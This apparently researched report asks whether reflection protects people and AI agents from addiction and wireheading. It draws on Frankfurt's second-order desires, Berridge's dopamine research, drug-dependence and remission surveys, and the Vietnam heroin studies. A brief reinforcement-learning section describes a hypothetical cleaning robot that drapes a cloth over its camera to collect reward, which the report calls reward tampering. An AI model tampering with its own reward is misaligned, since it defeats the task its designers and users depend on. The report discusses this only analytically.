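# How far reflection protects people and AI agents from addiction and wireheading

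## What it means to resist a drug, an electrode or an easy pleasure

Addiction is a condition in which a person keeps taking a drug or repeating an activity despite harm that they can often see. For example, a smoker holding a cigarette after dinner may know roughly what smoking does to her lungs and wish she did not want to smoke. Whether she lights it depends on how strong the craving is, and perhaps also on what she thinks of the craving. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how much that opinion can affect what she does. The question has recently extended to machines, because engineers train many AI systems with numerical rewards, and such a system can sometimes find a way to collect the reward without doing the work.

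In this report, a drive is a standing motivation, such as hunger or curiosity, that certain signals relieve or reward. An easy satisfier relieves a drive with little effort but without providing what acting on the drive normally provides. Cigarettes are an example, because nicotine acts on brain systems that ordinarily respond to things like food and company, but it provides neither. Reflective rejection means refusing a satisfier, or wishing to be rid of it, after considering what it does and what one values.

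### How a signal comes apart from its goal

For much of the twentieth century, as Berridge (2018) recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, psychologists used "drive" in a narrower sense, to mean an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to act, and they took reward to be relief from that state. Several experiments counted against this view. Some rats that could press a bar to pump food straight into their stomachs never pressed it, and in studies where rats did press, they got only about 30% of the calories they would normally eat. Rats learned to press the bar when the infusion came with a mouthful of saccharin. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

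So the animals were working largely for the taste of food, but not for taste alone, since saccharin without the calories did not keep the rats pressing either. Taste is a proxy, a signal that usually accompanies a goal and that the animal pursues in its place. This does little harm while nearly everything sweet contains calories, but it does more harm once people can make sweetness without calories.

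Such signals can be very coarse. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reviewed experiments in which animals responded to one or two features of an object and ignored the rest. Male sticklebacks, a kind of small fish, invariably courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly like an egg-filled female's, but took little notice of a real dead stickleback with a belly of ordinary size. A robin holding a territory attacked a tuft of red feathers but left alone a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

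An animal that responds to some feature of a natural object may respond more strongly to an exaggerated version, which biologists call a supernormal stimulus. In Tinbergen's tests, small songbirds preferred a bright blue dummy egg with black polka dots to their own pale eggs, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off it. His pupil Gerard Baerends made about two hundred fake eggs and tried them on a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to *Baerends' eggs*, a University of Groningen museum page about the work, dots and colour mattered little and no gull would retrieve a flat egg, but the birds did everything they could to get a big, rounded one back into the nest. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives chocolate as a human counterpart, because sugar and fat are both rewarding to taste and manufacturers have tuned their recipes for maximal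 effect.

Wireheading goes further by acting directly on one's own reward or pleasure signal instead of on the outside stimuli that normally produce it. The word comes from experiments in which researchers put an electrode in an animal's brain and let the animal switch on the current. Rats worked eagerly for the current, and so did some psychiatric patients with similar implants.

### Five outcomes that pass for resistance

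Animals sometimes resist exaggerated signals, so resistance is not limited to creatures that can think about their desires. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes an experiment in which barn swallow parents heard the begging calls of cuckoo chicks. The researchers expected the parents to bring more food, but they did not, and the males brought less. Tinbergen's review describes a cichlid fish whose males, when raised in isolation, would court a silvery ball. Males raised among their own kind courted only live females and refused even accurate models. Ordinary experience had made them harder to fool, and we need not assume that any of them thought it over.

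The same caution applies to people, because "she resisted" can describe at least five different histories. Sometimes we use it for only one of them, to contrast it with the rest. In the table, "capture" means that a person can no longer easily take the thing or leave it. Most large surveys of drug use rely on a diagnosis of dependence as the closest available measure of capture.

| Outcome | A smoker's version | How it can happen with little or no reflection |
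|---|---|---|
| Never trying | She has never smoked. | Nobody she knows smokes, or she fears the law or her parents. |
| Trying without capture | She smoked at parties for a year and drifted away from it. | Cigarettes made her feel sick. |
| Stopping after capture | She smoked a pack a day for ten years and gave up. | The price doubled, or she moved away from everyone she smoked with. |
| Continuing while disapproving | She smokes and wishes she did not. | Hardly at all, though the disapproval may be no more than a repetition of what her doctor told her. |
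| Continuing with approval | She smokes, has thought about the risks, and accepts them. | She has never examined the habit and says she is happy with it when somebody asks. |

Abstinence by itself tells us little about whether reflection protects people from addiction. Almost nobody in a country may take a drug because most people considered it and declined, or because it is hard to get. Trying a drug without becoming addicted is somewhat better evidence, because the person had access to it, but many such cases can be explained by dislike of the effect rather than by values. The effect of reflection is most likely to show when people quit after becoming addicted, though even then a change of surroundings can be the cause.

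The outcomes also describe periods of a person's life more than types of people. Our smoker may disapprove of smoking but continue at thirty, and have stopped by forty. A survey will count her as a failure of reflection if it ends when she is thirty, but may count her as a success if it follows her for another decade.

### The unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton

Approval and disapproval differ in the attitude someone takes to their own desire, and the usual vocabulary for such attitudes comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some desire. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wants not to want it has a first-order desire to smoke and a second-order desire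 to be rid of that desire.

Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves the person to act, and a second-order volition as the wish that a particular desire be one's will. Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. The physician wants to have the craving but wants it not to move him to act, and he might even make sure that he could not get the drug.

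Frankfurt's addicts have the same physiological condition and the same craving, which he stipulates none of them can resist. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. Because he has sided with his desire to abstain, he can sensibly say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt concludes that the willing addict's will is not free, since he would take the drug whatever he thought about it. Yet he takes it freely, and may be responsible for doing so, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

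The wanton has no second-order volitions. He may have conflicting desires, even a desire for the drug and a desire to refrain, but he does not care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt puts all non-human animals and very young children in this class. One example is a herring gull that Tinbergen studied, which had conflicting urges but, as far as anyone can tell, did not care which one it acted on. Tinbergen gave the gull a wooden egg of the normal shape but painted an intense red. The shape prompted the bird to sit and the colour prompted it to peck, so it kept starting to sit down and then breaking off to attack the egg. If it did settle, it stayed.

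Frankfurt's wanton can reason well. He may plan cleverly to obtain his drug, but he does not care whether his desire for it is worth having, so intelligence and foresight do not amount to reflection in the relevant sense. Frankfurt also allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. Someone who wishes she did not smoke has a second-order desire, but that alone does not mean she has reflected on her desire to smoke and rejected it.

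The table also has no place for the wanton, who continues without approving or disapproving. Real people are probably wanton about many of their habits, much of the time. Questionnaires tend to hide this, because asking a smoker whether she would like to stop is likely to make her form a view she didn't have before.

The bigger limitation is that Frankfurt stipulated an irresistible craving, because he wanted to isolate what the addicts think of it. His unwilling addict gives in by definition, so the example is no evidence that real unwilling addicts do. We would have to study drug users to learn whether, and how often, real cravings overpower second-order desires.

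Reflection also doesn't always lead people to reject a compulsion. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, compare addiction with anorexia, an eating disorder in which people starve themselves, sometimes to death. In their account, a typical addict started taking the drug because it was pleasant, no longer enjoys it and now wants to quit, but that desire is weaker than the habit. Some patients with anorexia, by contrast, may get no pleasure from losing weight and still endorse their motive for doing it, because they value thinness as an end. One can reply that the illness has shaped these values, and Maslen and colleagues accept that such a patient's goals are partly bound up with the disease. If so, reflection protects only people whose values the satisfier, or the illness, has not already altered.

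### Wanting without liking

People can pursue things they neither approve of nor enjoy, in part because the pull toward a reward (wanting) and the pleasure it gives (liking) depend on partly separate brain systems. Berridge came to this view reluctantly, having thought in the 1980s, like most of his colleagues, that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. His group measured liking in rats by the characteristic mouth and tongue movements that rats, like human babies, make when they taste something sweet. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still made those movements normally but no longer had any motivation to eat. Electrical stimulation that released dopamine made rats eat avidly but did not increase the signs of pleasure. In later human studies, drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced how much people said they wanted more of a drug or food but did not change how much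 pleasure they reported.

Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and 15% or more of the patients who take them develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, that seem to bring no extra enjoyment. These patients had previously shown little sign of becoming addicts, and the compulsions typically decline when doctors reduce the dose, so poor reflection is probably not to blame.

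Berridge believes that repeated drug use does something similar and longer-lasting, leaving the dopamine system over-responsive to drug cues for years after a person stops. He is arguing for his own theory, and some researchers still hold that addicts are mainly escaping withdrawal. If he is right, our smoker may correctly conclude that she no longer enjoys cigarettes and still crave them just as much. But she can make use of the craving's timing. In rats, the surge of craving that a cue sets off fades within about a minute of the cue's disappearance, even while dopamine stays high.

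### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

Artificial agents need a vocabulary of their own. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation and acts, and a procedure that its designers have set up returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does. In symbols, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward the agent can expect,

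r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1, that makes later rewards count for a little less.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute its camera registers no dirt. It might learn to clean, but it might also learn to park facing a blank wall or drape a cloth over the camera, because the camera's reading is only a proxy for a clean floor. Draping the cloth is the nearest thing a robot has to wireheading. It is a form of reward tampering, which means changing the process or the inputs that determine the reward.

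A trained agent does not necessarily want reward. The training procedure uses reward to change the policy, and a robot that has earned points only by cleaning may have learned to clean without wanting the points. If it discovered that it could cover the camera, whether it did so would depend on how it had learned and on whether it plans. Even a robot that plans very well could be a rational wanton, able to work out how to satisfy its desires but indifferent to which of them it acts on.

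### What would count as evidence

The question is whether reflection reliably keeps people and machines from settling for the easiest way to satisfy their drives. A case helps answer this only if the easy option is within reach and works on the agent, and the agent roughly understands what it does. A person who refuses under those conditions, and keeps refusing when they face no punishment, is evidence that reflection protects. So is an artificial agent that has worked out how to raise its own reward, would face no penalty for doing so, and still doesn't do it.

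People who sincerely disapprove of their addiction but continue for decades are evidence that reflection doesn't protect people, or at least that it needs help. If outcomes vary widely with price or surroundings while people's values stay the same, that is also evidence against reflection, because these conditions then explain most of the refusals. People's own accounts of why they stopped are limited evidence. Berridge cites a good deal of research in which people explaining their choices construct reasons that had little to do with those choices, and a former smoker would construct the same kind of reason by saying "I decided my health mattered more."

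Users who approve of their own drug use are a difficult case for the claim that reflection protects people from addiction. Some of them haven't thought hard enough about the drug, and the drug may even be the reason. But showing this takes independent evidence, such as ignorance of the risks or a change of mind after a month without the drug. If approval alone counted as proof of too little reflection, no observation could show that reflection had failed.

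## Drug use: how many people abstain, become dependent and stop

In a given year, the great majority of people use no drug other than alcohol or tobacco. About 331 million people, or 6.2% of those aged 15 to 64, used another drug in 2024, according to the United Nations estimate in UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). The share was 5.2% a decade earlier. Cannabis had 256 million users, and opioids, the family of drugs that includes heroin, had 63 million.

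*Association of Cohort and Individual Substance Use With Risk of Transitioning* (Degenhardt, Bharat and colleagues, 2019) combined interviews with 90,027 adults in 25 countries. About a quarter (24.8%) had at some point used an illegal drug, or taken a prescription drug in a way no doctor had prescribed. This figure includes people who tried a drug long ago and lost interest, whom a one-year count leaves out.

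The other three quarters, who never used drugs, have the best record of resistance, but it is hard to credit reflection with much of it. The share of people who had ever used drugs was 1.3% in Iraq, 7.0% in Japan and 44.2% in the United States. Some Iraqis may have hidden their drug use from interviewers, but it is still implausible that the gap is this large because Americans think less about drugs than Iraqis do.

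People were also more likely to start using drugs if more of their compatriots of about the same age already had. Each additional 10% of the age group who had used drugs was associated with 12% higher odds of starting, even after Degenhardt and colleagues adjusted for the person's own history with alcohol. Among people who had started, drug use in their age group did not predict who would develop a disorder. *The epidemiology of drug use disorders cross-nationally*, which draws on the same surveys, reports a similar pattern. Lifetime drug disorders were about five times as common in rich countries (4.8% of adults) as in the poorest group (0.9%). Past-year disorders also varied with national income, but not significantly among people who had used drugs. Countries with little addiction therefore probably have less of it mainly because fewer people use drugs, not because their users are better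 at avoiding addiction.

### From first use to dependence

Of the people in the 25 countries who had ever used drugs, 14.0% had developed a drug disorder. That figure combines two diagnoses from DSM-IV, the psychiatric manual in force until 2013. A person has dependence if they show at least three of seven signs within a year. These signs include withdrawal symptoms, needing larger doses and taking more than intended. Abuse means that the drug keeps causing trouble, for example at work or with the law, in someone who isn't dependent. Psychiatrists usually regard abuse as milder. It was also more common, affecting 9.1% of users, compared with 5.0% for dependence.

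One of the seven signs of dependence is a lasting wish or failed attempts to cut down. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is therefore a little more likely to meet the criteria for dependence than his willing addict, who would never try to cut down.

The figure of one in seven also depends heavily on who counts as a user. In Italy, 66.8% of adults had used drugs and only 3.7% of those users had developed a disorder, while in Australia the figures were 21.4% and 35.1%. Part of this gap is probably due to the survey questions. Interviewers in Italy asked three separate questions about each kind of prescription drug, so the users they counted likely included many people who had once taken a few extra pills.

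Following the users of one drug at a time over the years is more informative. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) did this for four drugs, using data from the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC), whose interviewers questioned about 43,000 American adults in 2001 and 2002 and went back to them a few years later. Drug Policy Facts, an online reference, reproduces the study's main figures.

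| Drug | Users in the study | Dependent within 10 years of first use | Dependent at some time in their life | Years until half of all cases had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 |

The lifetime figures are estimates, since most of the people interviewed still had much of their lives ahead of them. The researchers took each year after first use in turn and worked out what share of users who were not yet dependent became so in that year. If those yearly chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, the share who have become dependent after n years is

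1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Even a small yearly risk of dependence adds up. If 1% of a drug's not-yet-dependent users became dependent each year, about 10% of the original group would have become dependent after ten years and 39% after fifty.

Nicotine roughly follows this pattern, which is why its ten-year figure is so much lower than its lifetime figure. After ten years, about the same share of users have become dependent on nicotine as on cocaine. But by then, about 70% of the cocaine users who will ever become dependent have done so, compared with less than a quarter of the nicotine users. The most likely reason is that people who try cocaine mostly give it up or become dependent early, while smokers go on smoking. The 67.5% lifetime figure for nicotine may not hold for someone who starts now, because the data for the later years can only come from people who took up smoking decades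 before 2001, when cigarettes were more acceptable.

These figures fit poorly with the idea that reflection protects people if they have time for it. Smokers typically have many years between their first cigarette and dependence to think about what they are doing, yet they are more likely to become dependent than users of any other drug in the table.

Heroin users become dependent much faster. About 30% of new users in the United States become dependent within a year, according to Michigan State University's *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent* (2018), which describes a study of data from 2002 to 2016. Earlier estimates had put the figure at 20% to 25%. *New study confirms faster youth transition to substance use disorders*, a summary of national data on young adults by the campaign group Drug Free America Foundation, reports that 30.9% of those who had used heroin had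 a heroin disorder within twelve months of first trying it, and 24.9% of methamphetamine users had a methamphetamine disorder within the same period.

Even for heroin, though, the share of users who become dependent can change over time. Reason's *Heroin Users Are Less Likely to Be Dependent*, a magazine article on later NESARC data, reports that the share of Americans who had ever used heroin rose from 0.33% to 1.61% between 2001–02 and 2012–13, while the share of those users who had ever had a heroin use disorder fell from 63% to 43%. Perhaps the newer users had fewer problems to begin with, or perhaps many had started too recently to have developed a disorder.

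Australian estimates are higher than the American ones, partly because "use disorder" is a broader category than dependence. *Conditional probabilities of substance use disorders and associated risk factors* (2019), based on a 2007 survey of 8,841 Australian adults, puts the share of users who develop a use disorder in their lifetime at 50.4% for stimulants, 46.6% for opioids, 37.5% for alcohol and 34.1% for cannabis. In both the American and Australian figures, most people who use cannabis or alcohol do not develop the disorder being measured. In the Australian figures, opioid users are almost as likely to develop one as not.

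Some people avoid addiction through luck in how a drug feels to them rather than through reflection. In *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders*, Smith and Grisel (2026) reviewed studies of people's first reactions to drugs and found that those who enjoyed the first experience more, and suffered less from it, were generally more likely to develop a disorder later. Some people carry gene variants that make a toxic by-product of alcohol build up in the body, so a small drink leaves them flushed and nauseous, which limits how much they go on to drink. In a New Zealand study of people who had used cannabis before they were 16, a pleasant early reaction predicted dependence by age 21.

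Nicotine is again an odd case. Among adolescents who had inhaled cigarette smoke, relaxation after the first inhaled cigarette strongly predicted later dependence, but so did dizziness and nausea. Smith and Grisel suggest that people who get dizzy may feel all of nicotine's effects strongly, including the pleasant ones. So a smoker who quit because cigarettes made her feel sick may have been at higher risk of dependence than most.

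### How long dependence lasts

Researchers count a person as in remission if they once met the criteria for dependence but have not met them for at least a year. They can estimate the proportion in remission from survey data as (L − C)/L, where L is the share of adults who have ever been dependent and C is the share who have been dependent in the past year. Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, applied this formula to the major American surveys and found that between 76% and 83% of people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug no longer were. An older survey gave 57%, but it counted abuse together with dependence and required former users to have no symptoms.

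Figures from elsewhere are similar. In the 25 countries, 70.7% of people who had ever been dependent were in remission, and *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* reports that 72% of Canadians who had been dependent on cannabis were in remission. However, people can recover from dependence on one drug and still be unwell. Only 53% of those Canadians had been free of mental illness, addiction and suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 92% of people who had never been dependent on cannabis.

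The speed of remission varies greatly between drugs. Lopez-Quintero's team estimated it from the same NESARC interviews in *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine* (2011). Heyman, a psychologist at Boston College, then looked for the simplest curve that fit their results. He found that each year a roughly constant proportion of the people who were still dependent stopped being so, however long they had been dependent. We can therefore describe remission by a half-life, the time it takes for half of the cases to end. The half-life was 4 years for cocaine, 6 for cannabis, 16 for alcohol and about 30 for nicotine.

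With a half-life of h years, the share in remission after t years should be

1 − 2^(−t/h)

For cocaine after ten years this is 1 − 2^(−10/4), or about 82%. The table sets the formula's predictions beside the survey's results.

| Drug | Half-life | Yearly chance of remission | 10 years: formula | 10 years: survey | 15 years: formula | 15 years: survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 16% | 82% | 79% | 93% | 89% |
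| Cannabis | 6 years | 11% | 69% | 69% | 82% | 81% |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 4% | 35% | 40% | 48% | 49% |
| Nicotine | 30 years | 2% | 21% | 20% | 29% | 28% |

That is a very good fit for a formula with one adjustable number. It fits less well for the people who take longest to stop, because it assumes that everybody eventually does. It predicts that about 2% of cocaine cases will be unresolved after 23 years, but the survey found 5%. Heyman's own fitted curves allow for some people never stopping, and level off at 98% for cocaine, 94% for cannabis and 95% for alcohol.

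People who become dependent on illegal drugs typically do so at about the age of 20, so these half-lives imply that most people who become dependent on cocaine or cannabis are no longer dependent by 30. The pattern is similar for prescription drugs. In *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time prescription drug use disorders*, Blanco, Secades-Villa and colleagues (2013) found that half of all disorders involving opioid painkillers, sedatives, tranquillisers or stimulants had ended within four to five years.

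Many people who stop being dependent on alcohol still drink. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* (Dawson, Grant and colleagues, 2006) looked at 4,422 people in NESARC who had been dependent on alcohol before the past year. Of these, 25.0% were still dependent, 27.3% no longer met the criteria but still had some symptoms, and 11.8% had no symptoms but drank enough to be at risk of relapse. Another 17.7% had become low-risk drinkers, and 18.2% had given up drinking.

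The same analysis gives a more hopeful picture of alcohol dependence than its 16-year half-life does. Among people whose dependence had begun at least 20 years earlier, 6.9% were still dependent, whereas a 16-year half-life would leave 42% not in remission after 20 years. The two analyses probably defined remission differently, with the one that produced the 16-year half-life counting many people who still had a few symptoms as not yet in remission.

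### What people say made them stop

Former addicts tend to give moral and practical reasons for stopping. *Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013) draws on interview studies in which people said they wanted to be better parents, make their own parents proud, or stop embarrassing their families. Others mentioned money, fear of the courts, or being tired of the trouble that comes with an illegal habit.

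Wanting to be a better parent is about as close as this evidence comes to reflective rejection. But people often construct reasons for their choices afterwards, as Berridge's examples showed. Studies that recruit people who have already recovered also have no comparison group, a problem Dawson and colleagues point out for alcohol. Parents who are still dependent may want to be better parents just as much.

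People usually stopped without professional help. Only 16% of the people in NESARC who were currently dependent on drugs were in any kind of treatment, even though the survey counted self-help groups, religious counselling and emergency room visits. This doesn't prove that most people recover without treatment, since they may get it at another time. Dawson and colleagues have better evidence for alcohol, because they asked formerly dependent drinkers whether they had ever had help, and 25.5% had. They estimate that 35.9% of these drinkers had fully recovered and that 24.4% had done so without treatment, which is about two thirds of those who recovered. Treatment is even less common worldwide. One in 12 people with a drug disorder receives it, and among women one in 23, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026).

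### Whether addiction is a disease or a choice

Heyman takes all this as evidence against the most influential theory of addiction. Nora Volkow and other heads of the US government's institutes on drugs and alcohol have described addiction as a chronic, relapsing brain disease, comparable to diabetes or Alzheimer's. On this view, heavy drug use changes the brain in ways that make further use compulsive, and addicts may need treatment for the rest of their lives. Heyman argues instead that addicts choose to take drugs, though not wisely. A drug's benefits come immediately and most of its harms come later, so someone who considers only the options of the moment may choose it every time and still end up with a life they would not have chosen. Heyman opposes the disease theory, which may have better defences than the ones he reports, but evidence can partly settle several of the disagreements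 between the two sides.

A year without symptoms may be only a pause before relapse. Moos and Finney (2011), whose criticism Heyman discusses, object that a single interview can't establish the course of an addiction. Heyman replies that his curves count anyone who has relapsed as not having remitted. He also collected studies that had followed treated addicts through at least three later check-ups. In these, the proportion in remission rose from one check-up to the next, which would be very unlikely if most people who stopped soon started again. But many participants had dropped out or died, and he had to assume that their results lay halfway between the best and the worst case. Most soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam also stayed off it, and urine or hair tests supported their reports.

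The surveys also tend to leave out prisoners, the homeless and the dead, because they interview households. One group of critics calculated that including people in jails and prisons would add about 25% to the number of addicts. Heyman worked out how this would change a remission rate of 80%. Suppose a survey found 100 people who were ever dependent, of whom 80 had stopped, and missed another 25. If none of the 25 had stopped, the true rate would be 80 out of 125, or 64%. If half of them had, it would be 74%. For the true rate to be 20%, the survey would have to have missed 300 people, all still addicted.

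This arithmetic is convincing for cannabis and cocaine as Americans used them around 2001, but it is less reassuring about the most severe cases. Dawson and colleagues note that surveys that ask people about their past exclude those who have died, who were arguably the most severely ill and the least likely to have recovered. This bias is probably larger for opioids than for alcohol. It may also have grown since NESARC's interviews, because UN researchers report that traffickers are turning to synthetic opioids, some more potent than fentanyl.

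Heyman concludes that there is a single group of addicts, some of whom happen to take longer to stop, because the yearly rate of stopping stays constant in the NESARC data. Defenders of the disease theory could also say that the surveys mix heavy users who can stop with true addicts who cannot, but then the rate should fall over time. For example, if half of all dependent users had a 30% chance of stopping each year and the other half had a 2% chance, 16% of the whole group would stop in the first year. Ten years later, nearly everyone in the first half would have stopped, and the yearly rate would have dropped to about 3%.

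The argument is a good one, but a constant average rate of stopping can hide changes in each person's chance of stopping. The people who stop most easily tend to do so early, which would lower the average over time. If people also find it easier to stop as they get older, the two effects could cancel out. The estimates for later years are also scattered for cocaine and cannabis, and they rest on small numbers of people. The surveys do establish that some people fit the description of a chronic disease. About 5% of those who become dependent on cocaine are still dependent well into their forties, and more than 15% of dependent drinkers remain heavy drinkers well into their sixties. Much of the early research on addiction studied people like these, often men with long arrest records whom a court had sent for treatment, which helps explain why researchers came to think that addiction never ends.

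The remaining disagreement is over the word "compulsive". Heyman points out that nobody recovers from Alzheimer's disease to win back their children's respect. He grants that drugs change the brain and that genes affect who becomes an alcoholic, but genes also affect people's religious and political beliefs, which we don't call compulsive. As of 2013, he wrote, no published study had shown that these brain changes cause compulsive use. If they did, he argues, longer exposure should make quitting harder, and the constant yearly rate of quitting suggests that it doesn't.

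All this is evidence against compulsion in Frankfurt's sense, a craving that nobody could resist. It is weaker evidence against compulsion in a looser sense, a craving so strong that people act on it far more often than they would like but can still resist it when enough is at stake. Berridge's over-responsive dopamine system would produce that kind of craving. If compulsion is understood in this looser sense, the two accounts are fairly similar, and most of the survey evidence is compatible with both.

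The dispute matters less to the question of reflection than it may seem to. Even if Heyman is right that addicts stop by choice, they may do so without reflection. Frankfurt's wanton could choose to give up cocaine because its price tripled or the risk of arrest rose, without ever having asked whether his desire for it was worth having.

### Price, law and information

There is a good deal of evidence that outside conditions account for much of the quitting. Until 1914 Americans could buy opiates at a pharmacy or order them by post from Sears Roebuck, and historians estimate that there were 200,000 to 300,000 addicts. The Harrison Act of that year made non-medical use illegal. Heyman recounts that middle-class drinkers of laudanum, a medicine made from opium, all but disappeared. Young, mostly unemployed heroin users did not, and as prices rose they began injecting the drug to get more out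 of it. The laudanum drinkers were respectable people with more to lose from an arrest, and it is unlikely that they all changed their minds about opium in 1914. In Canada during the Prohibition years, the price of alcohol rose sharply although drinking remained legal, and cases of cirrhosis, a liver disease that comes mostly from heavy drinking, fell by about a third.

The half-lives may be further evidence. Rats take cocaine much more readily than nicotine, yet people stay dependent on nicotine about seven times as long as on cocaine. Heyman believes this is mainly because cigarettes are legal and easy to get. Smokers may also have less reason to quit quickly, because a heavy smoker can usually keep a job and a family, while a heavy cocaine user often can't.

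Prison restricts the supply of drugs more drastically than any law, although not completely. Between 50% and 60% of people who used drugs before prison stop once they are inside, according to recent surveys reviewed in *Drug use among people in prison* (Favril, Strang and Fazel, 2025). Scarcity and high prices are part of the reason, but many people in a survey of 800 French prisoners said they had stopped by personal choice. For some, the choice seems not to last after release, since the risk of dying from drugs is especially high in the first two weeks.

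The effect of ageing is harder to assess. In 1962 Charles Winick noticed that heroin addicts tended to disappear from an official register by their late thirties, and he proposed that they "matured out" of addiction. If so, the chance of stopping should rise over the years, but on average it doesn't. However, people also marry and find jobs as they get older, and both are associated with remission. Among Americans who were dependent on cocaine, half of white people were in remission after about 3 years and half of Black people after about 8. The difference disappeared when researchers accounted for marriage and high school completion. This doesn't settle whether marriage or remission comes first, because stopping cocaine presumably also makes it easier to marry and stay married.

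None of these studies measured people's values. Heyman acknowledges that his list of influences on quitting leaves out attitudes and ideas, so it is unknown how much of quitting reflection explains. The best indirect evidence comes from smoking. American cigarette sales fell markedly after *Reader's Digest* published a widely read article on the health risks in 1954. They began a long decline in 1964, when the US Surgeon General released a report linking smoking to lung cancer. This decline started before the tax increases, smoking bans and warning labels, and more educated people were more likely to quit.

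The Surgeon General's report didn't itself make cigarettes more expensive or harder to find. If it caused the decline, it must have done so by changing what smokers believed, and some of them must then have weighed those beliefs against the wish to smoke. Any effect was slow, since the NESARC interviews still showed a half-life of about 30 years for nicotine dependence nearly forty years after the report, when almost every American smoker must have known that smoking causes lung cancer.

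## Heroin in Vietnam and cocaine in the laboratory: what alternatives do

American smokers' beliefs and surroundings changed together over several decades, so it is hard to tell which made people quit. American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam changed surroundings within weeks, when they flew home.

In 1971 two members of Congress came back from Vietnam claiming that 10% to 15% of servicemen there were addicted to heroin. *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reports that the government then began testing the urine of all servicemen due to leave. Those who tested positive for opiates had to stay and go through withdrawal, which delayed their return by about two weeks, but faced no other punishment. President Nixon's drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, also commissioned the researcher Lee Robins to find out what became of the men.

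Robins studied Army enlisted men because they spent their whole tour on Vietnamese soil, as she explains in her encyclopedia entry *Vietnam*. About 14,000 of them went home in September 1971. She drew two random samples of about 450 men each, one from the whole group to estimate how common addiction was and one from those who had tested positive to get enough heavy users to study. Her team interviewed 95% of the men selected 8 to 12 months after their return and got urine samples from 92%.

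The men had reasons to lie about drugs, so Robins's team stored the interviews under random numbers and kept part of the key abroad, so that nobody in either country could match a name to an interview. Of the men whose military records showed drug use, 97% admitted it. In 1974 the team interviewed 617 of the men again, along with 284 similar men who had never served.

| | Share of all the men |
|---|---|
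| Used heroin or opium in Vietnam | 43% |
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Addicted in Vietnam | about 20% |
| Used heroin in the first 8 to 12 months at home | 10% |
| Addicted in the first year at home | about 1% |
| Addicted in the second or third year at home | 2% |

*What the Infamous Heroin Study Said*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, quotes a 1977 paper by Robins and her colleagues on US soldiers who served in Vietnam. Heroin was widely available there, and 85% of the men said they had been offered it. More than half of those who tried it became addicted, as did 73% of those who used it at least five times. Yet only 12% of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam became addicted again within three years of returning home. Almost half of them used heroin again at least once in that time, so most of those who did so did not become addicted again.

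Many people refused to believe this at first. In earlier American studies, more than 90% of treated heroin addicts had relapsed within a year. Some critics suspected a cover-up, but an investigative journalist found no evidence of fraud.

Treatment explains very little of the result. Very few of the men who became addicted again sought treatment, and those who did relapsed as often as heroin addicts treated at Lexington, Kentucky. The compulsory withdrawal before departure may have helped, although withdrawal alone had kept few American addicts off heroin.

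### Why so few soldiers went back to heroin

Most of the veterans said that heroin was easy to get where they lived, but in the United States a single street bag cost $20 and was about 10% pure. In Vietnam, a day's supply had cost $6 and the heroin was about 90% pure.

Heroin that weak is hardly worth smoking, so American users mostly injected it. In Vietnam, 67% of users had smoked it, 24% had sniffed it and only 9% had injected it, so a soldier who wanted to keep using heroin at home would often have had to start injecting. *Post-Vietnam heroin use and injection by returning US veterans* (2003), an analysis of 374 men who had used heroin in Vietnam, found that most of those who used it more than five times after returning had tried injecting. Injection may partly be a sign of heavier addiction rather than a cause of it, since even in Vietnam 40% of the men who used heroin at least weekly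 for nine months or more had injected it.

Most of the soldiers had also used heroin for less than a year, and less than daily. This makes them a poor match for the addicts in the older treatment studies, who had typically been injecting for much longer.

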